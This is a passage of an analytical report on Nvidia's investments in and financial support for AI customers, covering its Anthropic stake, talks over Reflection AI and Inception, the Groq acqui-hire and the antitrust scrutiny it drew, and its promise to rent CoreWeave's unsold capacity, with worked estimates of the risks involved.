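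Cape Fear Advisors suggests that the November purchase fulfilled Nvidia's 2025 promise, but calls this its own inference. The amounts match, but if Nvidia had already paid part of the $10 billion in February, at least some of the November money must be new. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reports that Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards earlier commitments, according to the final prospectus Anthropic had to give investors. No one has reported a similar statement about Nvidia, so its total is most likely between $10 billion and $20 billion.

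Nvidia's stake depends heavily on how much it invested in February, when Anthropic's shares were much cheaper. Anthropic sold shares in May for $58.90 each, adjusted for a later split, at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. At the February valuation of $380 billion, the price would have been roughly $25. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at that price, it got about 200 million shares, more than it bought for twice as much money in November, and it now owns about 2.4 percent of Anthropic. If it had invested the whole $10 billion in February, it would own about 3.9 percent.

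Nvidia's filings contain little information about its investment in Anthropic. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors found that Nvidia had last named Anthropic in a quarterly report from November 2025. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia disclosed $20 billion of commitments to buy shares, without making clear whether they included the Anthropic purchase that closed three days later.

### What Anthropic owes its other suppliers

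According to Zinner, Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments in the autumn of 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September. Anthropic must pay much of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists such minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table compares the largest known commitments with the money the suppliers have invested in Anthropic.

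| Supplier | Main chips | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's funding of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Probably Google's TPUs | About $125.2 billion of rent over five years | $1 billion of shares and an offer of up to $42 billion in loans |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | 13.4% of the shares, with up to $10 billion more available |
| Amazon | Trainium, some Nvidia | At least $110.0 billion | 14.6% of the shares, and notes convertible into more |
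| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 | $1 billion of shares in November, plus an unknown part of the $5 billion promised in 2025 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Not known | $2.5 billion of shares, with up to $2.5 billion to follow |

TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent. The Microsoft commitment has grown by more than half from the original $30 billion, which is good for Nvidia. But Anthropic owes the three suppliers at the top of the table a total of about $357 billion, and most of that probably pays for chips that compete with Nvidia's.

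These figures understate Nvidia's business with Anthropic. Amazon also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic arranged to use Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The four known amounts in the table total only about $404 billion, less than half of the $900 billion, and outsiders can't tell which chips the rest will pay for.

Some of Anthropic's other suppliers finance their sales more directly than Nvidia does. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes vendor financing in the form of Broadcom loans that Anthropic can use to pay the rent it owes Broadcom. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it borrowed the full amount, Broadcom would be lending it a third of the rent. AMD's promise to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares depends on the delivery and deployment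 of AMD's chips, much as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI would have under the 2025 plan.

### Buying shares to keep a customer

Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to want a closer relationship with Anthropic. Switching chip makers is expensive, but Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to switch. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), Anthropic says it can direct workloads to different hardware based on price and performance. It is also forming a team to design its own chips.

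Chip suppliers are competing mostly for Anthropic's future orders. Anthropic has to pay for the Google capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it, so it has little reason to move that work to Nvidia. When it needs more capacity, it can ask several suppliers for a price. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If enough did, Anthropic would have too much compute and might stop ordering from anyone.

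A few extra orders would justify Nvidia's investment. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin would bring Nvidia roughly $30 billion of gross profit, as calculated above. Even if the $10 billion of shares became worthless, the purchase would break even on average if it raised the chance of selling one additional gigawatt by 33 percentage points. If the shares lost half their value, about 17 points would be enough. The benefit is smaller while Nvidia's chips are in short supply.

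It is less clear how owning shares would win those orders. Nvidia can't vote on general matters, and even an ordinary shareholder with 1 or 2 percent has no say over which chips a company buys. The engineering partnership could more plausibly influence the choice. If Nvidia designs its next chips around Claude, they may run it more cheaply than a TPU does, and Anthropic would then buy them to save money. An investment may help start such a partnership, and it makes Anthropic's engineers more comfortable sharing their plans with Nvidia, because Nvidia would gain from Anthropic's success.

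Google and Amazon, though, have the same advantages and much larger stakes in Anthropic, so Nvidia's purchase looks partly defensive. Nvidia would stand out if it were the only large chip supplier that had not invested in the company.

Nvidia's 2025 promise to invest in Anthropic seems to have had a limited effect on where the company bought computing capacity. By May 2026, Anthropic had signed up for as much as five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, according to an announcement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor. Its initial commitment to Nvidia had been for up to one gigawatt. Anthropic clearly didn't feel obliged to stay with Nvidia, though it might have ordered less from the chipmaker without the investment.

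### Buying shares for the return

Nvidia may also have thought Anthropic was a good investment. Anyone who bought at about $25 a share in February had more than tripled their money by the IPO. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the IPO valuation of $1.1 trillion was about 17 times revenue. The reported price of Thinking Machines Lab is 80 to 400 times its revenue. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which made Nvidia's new holding worth about $10.7 billion.

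The terms of the November purchase also fit this explanation. Nvidia paid the market price, and no one has reported that the deal included a new order for its chips. Nvidia did not promise to keep the shares for a minimum period, as insiders usually do in an IPO. American rules generally make buyers of unregistered shares wait six months before selling them to the public, but after that Nvidia can take its profit.

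Even so, some signs suggest a commercial motive. A buyer interested only in the return would normally prefer ordinary shares, which it could vote and sell at once, to Class N shares at the same price. All seven buyers in the private sale make chips or supply computing capacity, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as primarily strategic business partners. But that may reflect whom Anthropic wanted as shareholders more than why they bought. Nvidia might also have struggled to get $10 billion of shares in a popular public offering.

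The contracts would be the best evidence of Nvidia's motive. If Nvidia gave Anthropic lower prices or earlier deliveries in exchange for shares, or could withhold money when Anthropic bought from a competitor, the investment was at least partly a way to win sales. Nvidia's behaviour after May 2027, when it can probably start selling its shares, will be weaker evidence, because a company that wanted only a return might either sell after a large rise or wait for a further one. If Nvidia kept buying shares at prices that independent investors refused to pay, that would be stronger evidence that it wanted more than a return.

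Anthropic's future orders could also help show whether its relationship with Nvidia affects which chips it buys, if outsiders learn enough about them. A shift towards Nvidia would suggest that the relationship mattered if TPUs were cheaper for the same work at the time, but would prove little if it followed the release of a better Nvidia chip.

The two investments probably had different purposes. Nvidia made its 2025 promise as part of a compute agreement, when Anthropic's annual revenue was smaller than the promised sum, so winning sales was very likely a main aim. By November 2026 Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees, so it could have paid the next year's $70.7 billion of commitments without Nvidia's money. The expected return is therefore a better explanation for Nvidia's later purchase. Thinking Machines Lab is closer to Anthropic's position in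 2025, because Nvidia would supply about half of its new cash and the lab has far less revenue to pay for the chips itself.

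## Nvidia, Reflection AI and other small developers

Reflection AI resembles Thinking Machines Lab more closely than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It is a young American company that trains open models on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $800 million in it by October 2026. That month the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection, hire its staff or invest more.

### From investor to possible buyer

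Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in 2024. Nvidia led its $2 billion round in October 2025, according to Riley's *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (2026). If the whole $800 million went into that round, Nvidia supplied 40 percent of the money, close to the half it was reportedly offering Thinking Machines Lab. But Nvidia also negotiated the price of the Reflection round, while it is apparently leaving that to Accel in the newer deal.

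In April 2026 Laskin said that Reflection's latest round had closed at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion. The company had not yet released a model. Its first, Beam, came out on 5 October. Beam is a Mixture-of-Experts model with 501 billion parameters, about half as many as Inkling. Reflection is pitching it as an alternative to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for coding and agent work.

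Reflection is renting Nvidia GB300 systems in Memphis from SpaceX for $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion in total. In July it signed a $1 billion contract with Nebius to rent Nvidia's newest chips (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*). Together the two contracts are worth about nine times Nvidia's investment in Reflection. If three-fifths of the rent pays for the systems, as in the earlier estimate for a Vera Rubin site, the contracts cover about $4.4 billion of hardware. Not all of that is necessarily extra business for Nvidia, because SpaceX may have bought its systems before it had Reflection as a customer.

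Reflection's SpaceX rent alone comes to $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the company raised in October 2025, so it has good reason to talk to a rich shareholder.

The Financial Times published its report on 10 October, five days after Beam's release. Its sources thought the two sides could agree within weeks, but that the talks could also collapse. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, adds that Bloomberg's own source described talks about more investment or computing power. The Financial Times is therefore the only source for a possible purchase.

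| Option | What Nvidia would get | What Reflection or its shareholders would get | Merger review before the deal closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | The whole company | The purchase price | Yes |
| Acqui-hire | Most of the staff and a licence | The licence fee and what is left of the company | Probably not |
| Larger stake | More shares | Cash | Depends on the size and purpose |
| More chips or compute | A bigger user of its systems, and perhaps shares | Compute | Not for the compute itself |

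Buying Reflection outright for $25 billion would cost Nvidia about twice the $12.93 billion it agreed in September to pay for the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If Nvidia instead gave Reflection computing power in exchange for shares, that would be a very direct form of vendor financing, since Reflection could hardly spend the investment on anything else.

Neither company appears to have announced a deal by early December. The talks may have lapsed, or Huang's resignation in November may have slowed them.

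### How an acqui-hire works

In an acqui-hire, the buyer pays a company for a licence to its technology and offers jobs to the people it wants, usually including the founders. The company continues to exist, with fewer staff and often a narrower business. It passes much of the licence fee on to its shareholders, including its investors. Investors in Thinking Machines Lab received no such payment when Meta and OpenAI hired its staff one by one.

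The main legal advantage is speed. Under American law, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before most acquisitions worth more than roughly $130 million, and then usually wait 30 days. The wait can last many months if the agencies ask for more information, and the agencies can sue to block the deal. A long wait is dangerous for an AI lab because its researchers may leave.

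The notification rule covers purchases of shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, because the seller keeps the technology and can license it to others. Hiring people doesn't require notification.

Buying even a small shareholding can require notifying the antitrust agencies. The law exempts stakes of up to 10 percent bought solely as an investment, but the agencies have long treated competition between the buyer and the company as a sign that the buyer has other aims. Nvidia publishes its own AI models, so it may have to notify the agencies before buying $2.5 billion of Thinking Machines Lab's shares. Such notifications are confidential. A waiting period after one would be an innocent explanation for why nobody has reported that the lab's funding round has closed.

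### The Groq deal

Nvidia made a deal of this kind in December 2025 with Groq, which designed chips for inference (running trained models). Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq kept its cloud business.

News reports put the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion at closing and $4 billion more within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia assigned only $2.5 billion of this to Groq's technology. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of the staff who join. Nvidia therefore accounted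 for the deal as the purchase of a business, although it had not bought Groq itself. Competition law has its own tests, so this doesn't prove that the deal was legally a merger, but it weakens the argument that Nvidia only licensed technology.

In February 2026, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, asked the two agencies to investigate such deals by Meta, Google and Nvidia, describing the deals as "de facto" mergers, according to *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Huang that the Groq agreement "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Senator Warren's office (2026) also pointed to an earlier Nvidia deal, its September 2025 licence from Enfabrica, a maker of chip-networking technology,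 and noted that the agencies can review such deals even without a notification.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq shortly after the deal was announced in December, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

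Nvidia replied that the Groq story showed "the American system working as designed" to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs and benefit consumers. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) objected that this defends the result without addressing whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. She also thinks the Justice Department has a hard case to make. Under antitrust law, the test is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Investigators would have to show that the deal worked like a merger because Groq, though it still exists, can no longer compete as it did.

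The delay already favours Nvidia. It now sells a Groq-branded processor as part of its Vera Rubin systems, and a court could hardly remove the engineers' knowledge from the product. A review before closing would have kept Groq as a competitor while the agencies decided.

An acqui-hire of Reflection would therefore avoid the wait, but it might still be investigated. Nvidia would also be repeating a deal structure while the government was examining why it chose that structure the first time. More cash or compute might be the safer outcome for Reflection's shareholders.

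### Inception and Mirendil

In November 2026 Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception, a two-year-old developer, for at least $500 million. The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* cites three people with knowledge of the discussions. The price is less than a day of Nvidia's profit, but an outright purchase at that price would require a merger notification.

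Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. Inception's models use diffusion, a method that developers first applied mainly to images. The model starts with an almost random version of the entire answer and improves all of it in repeated passes. An ordinary model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 50 (an invented figure). Each diffusion pass involves more arithmetic, but GPUs can do many calculations at once, and a model that writes single tokens leaves much of that capacity unused while the chip fetches data from memory.

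Inception's latest model, Mercury 3, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, enough for a two-page answer in about a second (Constantin, *Inception's Mercury 3*, October 2026). Makers of specialised inference chips sell mainly on speed, so Nvidia could compete better with them if customers can get similar speed from ordinary GPUs by changing the model.

Nvidia wants Inception's technology and researchers for Nemotron, its family of open models, according to *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper 星島日報. The proposed terms include bonuses for the new employees who meet certain targets. Microsoft had earlier shown interest in a similar deal. The talks began before Huang left, and the newspaper saw almost no sign that Nvidia would now withdraw.

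Nvidia also joined the $200 million seed round of Mirendil, a lab that uses AI agents to do AI research. In *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, Rojas (2026) does not name Nvidia among the investors in the November round.

### Why a chip maker wants open models

The largest developers of closed models are good but difficult customers for Nvidia, because they order enough to bargain over prices and several can use their own chips or another supplier's. An open model can be useful to thousands of companies and government agencies that will never design a chip. They buy standard hardware or rent it from a cloud company, and most of that hardware comes from Nvidia.

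Huang, then chief executive, made a version of this argument in August 2026. He said in Nvidia's results announcement that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that demand now also came from new labs and "a thriving open-model ecosystem". He was obviously addressing investors' worries about how much Nvidia depends on a few buyers.

Free models can also leave customers with more to spend on chips. Suppose a company pays $10 for a job on a closed model, of which $4 covers compute and $6 covers everything else, including the developer's profit. A cloud company charges $5 for the same job on an open model, which also uses $4 of compute. If the lower price leads the customer to run twice as many jobs, it still spends $10, but $8 of that now covers compute.

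The example depends on customers using more when prices fall, and on the open model needing as much compute as the closed one, though it often needs much less. Nvidia announced in February 2026 that four cloud companies had cut their AI costs by up to 90 percent by running open models on Blackwell chips. At that maximum saving, customers would have to run ten times as many jobs to spend as much as before. Many of Tinker's customers fine-tune small models to spend less on running them. Open models probably enlarge Nvidia's market over several years, but they may reduce what an individual company spends.

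Supporting American developers of open models also has political value for Nvidia, which needs the Trump administration's permission to export its chips. The administration hopes Reflection will rival DeepSeek. Nvidia's March 2026 agreement with Thinking Machines Lab fits the same policy because it includes a promise of wider access to open models.

### Competing with Nemotron

Nvidia has its own American open model, Nemotron, so it doesn't need Reflection or Thinking Machines Lab to provide one. Hundreds of its employees work on Nemotron, which it offers to companies and governments as an alternative to closed AI. Users include the consulting firm Booz Allen, the software company Palantir and several government agencies. 星島日報 puts Nvidia's spending on Nemotron at tens of billions of dollars, including several billion to obtain technology and researchers through acquisitions and similar deals.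 The total is hard to check and may include money that Nvidia plans to spend later. Even so, Nvidia seems to be spending far more on its own models than it has invested in Reflection.

This competition does Nvidia little harm, because Nvidia gives Nemotron away to sell hardware, and Beam and Inkling can increase demand for the same hardware. Several labs training separate models also buy more compute than one lab would, and they employ some researchers who would not work for a chip company.

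The developers have more to worry about, because Nvidia, their shareholder, publishes free models that compete with theirs, can afford to do so indefinitely and influences how quickly they get chips. Once it completes the Hugging Face purchase, it will also own the site where they distribute their models. If Nvidia receives confidential information as an investor, the developers have to trust it to keep their plans from its Nemotron team. Contracts can forbid such sharing, but outsiders don't know whether these do.

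Thinking Machines Lab charges customers for training Nemotron on Tinker as well as its own model, Inkling, so it can earn money even when they choose Nemotron. Reflection is not known to sell a comparable service, so it would suffer more if Nemotron became the standard American open model.

### Competing with Nvidia's largest customers

A good open model also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and their revenue pays for much of Nvidia's hardware sales. Reflection's two known contracts are worth $7.3 billion, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments. If cheap open models caused the large developers to cut their orders by even a few percent, Nvidia could lose more than Reflection will spend. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would also lose value. But Nvidia would gain whatever users of the open models spent on chips, which could be far more than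 the developer itself pays to rent them.

The danger looks small so far. Strong Chinese models are already free, so Beam and Inkling add price pressure mainly among customers who avoid Chinese models. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also find other buyers for any chips a large developer doesn't order.

Buying Reflection outright would be harder to explain to those customers than owning a few percent of it, because the hardware plans they already share with Nvidia would then go to the owner of a direct competitor. They might move more work to Google's or Amazon's chips, although both companies compete with them too. A minority stake in an independent lab gives Nvidia most of the chip demand with less risk of alienating these customers. That may be why Nvidia is offering to invest in Thinking Machines Lab and has not, as far as anyone has reported, tried to buy it.

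## Nvidia and CoreWeave: shares plus a promise to rent unsold capacity

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, so Nvidia's sales also depend on whether cloud companies can afford its chips. CoreWeave, an American neocloud with data centres in the United States and Europe, is the best-known example. Nvidia sells it chips, owns about 10 percent of its shares and has promised to rent capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else.

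### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips and repays its lenders with its customers' rent. In early December 2026 it set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for a contract with Meta, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). The lenders can seize the chips if CoreWeave doesn't repay the loan. Investors apparently offered to lend more than $8 billion.

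They were probably relying on Meta more than on CoreWeave. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop*, put CoreWeave's total debt at about $30 billion in June, triple that of a year earlier, with a speculative-grade credit rating. Its customers had signed contracts for $99.4 billion of future work by July. But CoreWeave has to buy the chips before it can collect rent on them, and it planned to spend $31 billion to $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

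On 15 October the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and five-year swaps on CoreWeave cost 1,194.5 basis points, or about 11.9 percent of the insured debt per year. Traders usually assume that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, which gives a rough estimate of the risk:

yearly default rate = 0.119 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.20

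chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.20) ≈ 63%

In June the swaps cost 452 basis points, which implies about a 31 percent chance of default. Such estimates tend to be too high because sellers charge extra for taking the risk, but a threefold rise in four months is still a bad sign. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that CoreWeave was getting stronger, that its cost of capital was falling and that Nvidia had no need to backstop it. He presumably meant that CoreWeave needed no new support, because Nvidia had been backing part of its capacity for a year.

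### Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave

Nvidia is CoreWeave's second-largest shareholder, with a 10 percent stake. The stake includes shares it bought for $2 billion in 2026, a purchase that Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion* describes as fresh support for CoreWeave's balance sheet.

The $2 billion would pay for only about 6 percent of CoreWeave's planned spending for the year. It can still help CoreWeave borrow, because shareholders lose their money before lenders do. For the same reason, Nvidia's stake would probably be worth little or nothing if CoreWeave went bankrupt.

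### The September 2025 agreement

CoreWeave and Nvidia signed the capacity agreement on 9 September 2025, as an order under a broader contract from April 2023. CoreWeave announced it six days later, and its shares rose 6.9 percent in early trading. Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters that the order had an initial value of $6.3 billion and required Nvidia, until 13 April 2032, to buy any capacity that CoreWeave had not sold to customers.

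Under Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, CoreWeave offers the reserved cloud capacity to other customers first, and Nvidia buys what is left. If CoreWeave rents out all of it, Nvidia pays nothing. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) described this as an agreement to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services. Nvidia said the agreement guaranteed that AI computing capacity would be in place when needed.

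The $6.3 billion works out to slightly less than $1 billion a year. At the rent calculated earlier for Vera Rubin systems, that would pay for about 74 megawatts, though older chips rent for less. The full $6.3 billion equals about 6 percent of CoreWeave's signed contracts, so most of the company's business depends on other customers.

CoreWeave also has to deliver the capacity and meet service requirements. Converge Digest reports that either company can end the agreement with 30 days' notice after a breach, or if the other enters insolvency proceedings that it hasn't resolved within 90 days. Nvidia's promise protects lenders if CoreWeave has too few customers, but if CoreWeave goes bankrupt for another reason, Nvidia may be able to end the agreement just when they need its money. A guarantee of the debt would protect them better.

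### How the promise helps a company borrow

Suppose a cloud company wants to build a $1 billion data centre, including $800 million of Nvidia systems. The site would cost $40 million a year to run and, if every chip were rented, would bring in $300 million a year for five years.

The lender charges 10 percent interest and wants full repayment within five years. It prepares for a bad case in which customers rent only half of the capacity, and it wants the company's cash in that case to be 1.25 times the yearly loan payment. On a five-year loan at 10 percent, the yearly payment is 26.4 percent of the amount borrowed, so:

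largest loan = yearly cash in the bad case ÷ 1.25 ÷ 0.264

The table compares the loan with and without a promise from Nvidia to rent all the unsold capacity at the normal price.

| Bad case, half the capacity unsold | Without the promise | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from customers | $150 million | $150 million |
| Rent from Nvidia | None | $150 million |
| Cash after running costs | $110 million | $260 million |
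| Largest loan | $333 million | $788 million |
| Money the company must find elsewhere | $667 million | $212 million |

With $667 million of its own, the company could build three data centres if it had the promise, but only one without it. Nvidia's sales would rise from $800 million to $2.4 billion before it had paid anything for the promise. In practice, lenders might also charge less interest, because Nvidia is much more likely to pay its rent than most AI companies.

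### What Nvidia owes if demand falls

In the same example, Nvidia's bill for each data centre depends on how much capacity other customers rent.

| Share of capacity that other customers rent | Nvidia pays per year | Nvidia pays over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 75% | $75 million | $375 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $750 million |
| None | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

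At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia made $600 million on the original chip sale. It would pay all of that back if 40 percent of the capacity went unsold for five years. But Nvidia would get computing capacity in return, which it could use to train its own Nemotron models or design new chips. If it paid out on a guarantee of a partner's debt, it might get nothing back.

Nvidia can easily afford the CoreWeave agreement by itself, since even the full $6.3 billion is only about nine days of its profit. The danger is that a fall in demand would affect many cloud companies at once, leaving Nvidia to pay rent on capacity it didn't need while selling fewer chips.

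Nvidia would also have to pay its own suppliers. It had $390 billion of supply commitments in November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. A year earlier the total was $50.3 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha, which reproduces remarks by Nvidia's finance chief. Nvidia needs the parts if sales keep growing, but in a slump it could be left with too many chips and too much rented capacity.

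### Nvidia's total commitments

The ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees was $118 billion in October 2026, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). About $105 billion of that is for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

Nvidia's promises to rent capacity are separate from its share purchases. In November 2025 Nvidia reported $26 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, up from $12.6 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha. The CoreWeave order may explain part of the increase, since the companies signed it during the quarter covered by the report.

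The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives the broadest recent count of Nvidia's exposure to AI cloud companies, more than $170 billion, based on Nvidia's filings up to the July quarter. Dina's *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (2026) divides this into as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, and more than $7 billion that Nvidia has invested or agreed to invest in the companies. The commitments include promises to buy capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default.

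| Type of support | Amount | Date | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | October 2026 | If a partner defaults and other conditions apply |
| Capacity purchases and other commitments | About $56 billion | July 2026 | As each contract requires |
| Investments in AI cloud companies | More than $7 billion | July 2026 | Already paid or agreed |

The $56 billion is The Information's figure of $164.5 billion minus the $108.5 billion of guarantees, assuming its count includes all of them. If the other commitments stayed the same after July, they and the guarantees totaled about $174 billion in October. Most of this supports OpenAI's campus, so the headline's "for Neoclouds" is misleading.

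### Similar deals with other cloud companies

In July 2026 Nvidia turned this kind of support into a standard offer. It gives smaller cloud companies financial guarantees that help them borrow for chips, and takes a share of their future revenue in return, according to Chen's *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (2026). Nvidia also hopes to depend less on the largest cloud companies. In some of the agreements, Nvidia promises to buy part of a site's capacity and takes a share of the site's revenue above a set threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026).

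These terms give Nvidia more than the CoreWeave agreement seems to. Nvidia collects part of the rent on chips it has already sold if the site does well, though it has to pay for unrented machines if the site does badly.

James (2026) reported in *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* that the first partners were Sharon AI and the Australian company Firmus, with up to 210,000 GPUs between them. That is about four-fifths of the number in a gigawatt Vera Rubin site. By late August Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments under the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

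The same article describes a dispute over how much control Nvidia wanted in return. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia told some cloud companies they could rent the chips only to customers Nvidia approved. According to the Journal, some partners objected, people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust law, and Nvidia put several deals on hold. Nvidia denied pausing the programme and said it "continues to evolve due to high demand". Both accounts could be true, since the Journal reported a pause in only some deals.

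Nvidia had a fair reason to want a say in choosing customers, because it would have to pay for capacity left empty if one failed. But a right to approve customers would also let it favour developers in which it owns shares, or turn away those that buy chips from its competitors.

Nvidia's support doesn't satisfy every investor. Firmus cancelled its stock-market listing in October after trying to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. John Pearce, who runs investments for a large Australian pension fund, liked the company's story but not its price. Nvidia, already a shareholder, was then discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a supplier takes a larger risk when it invests after others have refused.

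Colette Kress, who took over from Huang in November, has been more cautious. She told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help finance, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She also said the Ohio guarantee takes effect only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee.

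### What this means for Thinking Machines Lab

Suppose Thinking Machines Lab rents 100 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems from a cloud company for five years at $1.3 billion a year. The cloud company borrows to buy the systems from Nvidia for about $4 billion. If the lab runs out of money after two years, the cloud company loses $3.9 billion of expected rent, but Nvidia keeps the money from the sale.

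If the lab fails and Nvidia has made no promise, the loss falls on the cloud company's shareholders and then on its lenders. If Nvidia has promised to rent unsold capacity, it could owe up to the full $3.9 billion, or about half that if new customers take half the machines. Its shares in the lab would probably have lost most of their value too. Nvidia could therefore have more money at risk from the lab's failure than the $2.5 billion it reportedly wants to invest.

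Nvidia would make the promise to the cloud company, so its filings might not connect that risk with the lab. The lab would still benefit, because a cloud company that knows Nvidia will rent its empty machines can accept a young tenant with little revenue, and perhaps ask for a smaller deposit. Nvidia's July offer had this purpose, according to *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes it as opening Nvidia's GPUs to startups that could not previously afford them. The disadvantage is that cloud companies and their lenders have less reason to check whether the tenant can pay.

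Reflection AI already rents computing capacity from Nebius, a cloud company that Nvidia partly owns. But owning shares in Nebius doesn't oblige Nvidia to cover Reflection's rent, and neither company has announced a promise that would.

No comparable promise is publicly known for Thinking Machines Lab. Google Cloud, one of its two known hosts, is rich enough not to need Nvidia's help. Nvidia owns shares in the other, Crusoe, but the lab's contract there is small. The host of the Vera Rubin systems has not been named. CoreWeave and Nebius are plausible, since they were among the first cloud companies to receive those systems. If the lab chooses a company like these, Kress's stricter approach could affect how easily that company can borrow to serve a customer with so little revenue.

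## Whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales

Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and CoreWeave, and all five use its chips. The table compares what is publicly known about the deals.

| Company | Nvidia's money | Linked chip purchases | Does one depend on the other? | Who pays for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2.5 billion in talks; two earlier purchases, amounts not disclosed | At least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin, price not disclosed | Announced together in March 2026; terms of the new money not disclosed | Not disclosed, probably a cloud company |
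| OpenAI | $30 billion of shares; guarantees of up to $105 billion | 5 gigawatts, plus 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio | Shares: reportedly not. Guarantees: yes | Mostly not disclosed |
| Anthropic | $10 billion to $20 billion of shares | Up to 1 gigawatt in the 2025 agreement, mostly through Azure | Announced together in 2025; no condition published | Microsoft and other cloud companies |
| Reflection AI | $800 million of shares | Up to $7.3 billion of rent for Nvidia systems | Not disclosed | SpaceX and Nebius |
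| CoreWeave | About 10 percent of the shares, including $2 billion bought in 2026; a promise to rent up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity | Not disclosed in total | Shares: not disclosed. Promise: covers only capacity CoreWeave has built | CoreWeave, mostly with borrowed money |

All five needed more computing hardware than their revenue could pay for when Nvidia first backed them. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, while the four developers mostly rent them from other companies.

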